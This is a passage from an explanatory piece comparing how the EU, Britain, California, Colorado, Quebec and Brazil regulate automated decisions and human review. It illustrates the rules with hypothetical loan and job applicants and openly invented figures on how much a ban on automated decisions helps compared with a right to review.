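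These rules mention lending, but they wouldn't cover most of the information in Marta's loan application, because California's privacy law exempts information that federal financial privacy law already covers. A separate federal law entitles her to the reasons for a refusal, but not to a review by a person.

### Colorado, Quebec and Brazil

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before the original took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027. It covers important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so an employee making the final choice does not by itself exempt a company. After an unfavourable decision, the person can have incorrect data corrected and ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration.

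This would solve the problem that Article 22 creates when Jonas reads the file but overlooks the new contract, because the person affected could still ask for a second look. However, the company only has to provide the review as far as is commercially reasonable. If 5,000 rejected applicants each ask for a half-hour review, the company would need 2,500 hours and may well call that unreasonable. The qualification could therefore weaken the right where a system rejects the most people, much as the argument from volume does in the EU.

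In Quebec, a company must tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated means. On request, it must explain the reasons and main factors behind the decision and say which personal information it used. It must also let them submit observations to a staff member who can review the decision. These rules have applied since September 2023.

Quebec's rules apply however minor the decision, so they cover a refused €10 discount as well as a rejected job application. People don't have to show that the effect on them was "significant". But the company only has to let them be heard by someone who *could* review the decision. The law doesn't expressly require that person to reconsider it or reply with reasons. It also applies only to decisions made exclusively by automated means, so it leaves the same gap as Article 22.

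Brazil's data protection law lost its guarantee of a human reviewer before it took effect in 2020. The original 2018 law entitled people to have a natural person review a solely automated decision. In December of that year, the government kept the right to a review but removed the requirement that a natural person conduct it. Congress tried to restore a weaker version of the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, and the veto stood.

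According to the veto message, requiring human review would have made many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would have affected credit risk analysis. Brazilians can still request a review, but the company may use another program to do it.

Automated review isn't always worse for the person affected. If Marta sends proof of her permanent contract and the program reruns her score with the correct entry, she could have her loan within seconds, while a human reviewer might take three weeks to reach the same answer. Automated review doesn't help her when the problem is in the program itself. If the program can't take account of a year spent caring for a sick parent, for example, running it again would produce the same refusal.

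### One rejected applicant under three sets of rules

Suppose Nora is one of the 560 people whom the filter at Priya's company wrongly rejected. She has the required degree, but the software didn't recognise its unusual name. Nobody read her application, and the company used no sensitive data.

| | EU | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the software reject her alone? | Only under an exception, most likely necessity for a contract | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, after notice |
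| Could she opt out beforehand? | No specific opt-out, but the filter is unlawful without an exception | No specific opt-out | Only if neither the appeal nor the hiring exception applies |
| Can she get a person to look afterwards? | Yes, if the company relies on contract or consent | Yes | Only if the company relies on the appeal exception |
| What if a recruiter had clicked "confirm" without reading? | The decision is still solely automated | The decision is still solely automated | The technology still replaced human decision-making |
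| What if a recruiter had read her form but made the same mistake? | No right to a second review, unless the software's output counts as a decision | No right to a second review | No opt-out or appeal under these rules |
| Since when? | May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

After the rejection, Nora is in almost the same position in the EU as in Britain. If the EU company has a valid exception, she can ask a person to look at her application in either place, and correcting the mistake should take a few minutes. But only the EU company had to justify the filter before using it. The Commission's change, if it becomes law, would make the filter much easier to justify and bring the two systems closer together for ordinary data.

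In California she may get nothing, because the company could rely on the hiring exception and she would have to persuade a regulator that its filter doesn't work. The fifth row shows a weakness in all three: a careless but genuine human review takes away the right to a better one.

### How much does a ban add?

A ban on automated decisions should help people who never complain, because it pushes companies to have a person review a case before rejecting it. Whether it helps them depends on how good the reviewer is.

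Suppose the ban leads Priya's company to have recruiters read all 7,000 applications that the filter marks for rejection. Reading them takes about 583 hours at five minutes each. If the recruiters notice half of the 560 mistakes, they help 280 people, none of whom needs to know that anything went wrong.

Now suppose the law allows the filter and lets rejected applicants ask for a review. Only 28 of the 560 wrongly rejected applicants (5%) do so. They can explain what the software missed, so the reviewer corrects 80% of these cases, which helps about 22 people. This design would help 280 people only if more than six in ten of the wrongly rejected applicants asked for a review.

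These figures are invented, and the comparison depends heavily on the share of mistakes the recruiters notice. If they are rushed and notice only one in 25, the ban also helps about 22 people, and it takes the company 583 hours. A rate that low is quite possible, since Polish clerks changed fewer than one result in 100. A ban with poor reviewers may therefore be no better than a permission with a working right to review, and it can be worse if the recruiters' involvement means Nora loses her right to ask again.

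A ban still has one advantage even when reviewers are ineffective, because a regulator can stop a company from using a filter if no exception applies. Under the British design, a faulty filter can go on rejecting people as long as the company answers those who object. Other rules, such as those on accuracy and discrimination, may eventually stop it, but someone has to discover the fault first.

Legislators could also improve the second design by making it easier to ask for a review. The company could tell each applicant which requirement she had failed and let her reply in the same email. Nora would see at once that the software had misread her degree. If the share of wrongly rejected applicants who respond rose from 5% to 20% as a result, the review would help about 90 people. The company would also have 112 messages from people who met its criteria, many perhaps about the same fault, and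 could use them to correct the filter for everyone else.
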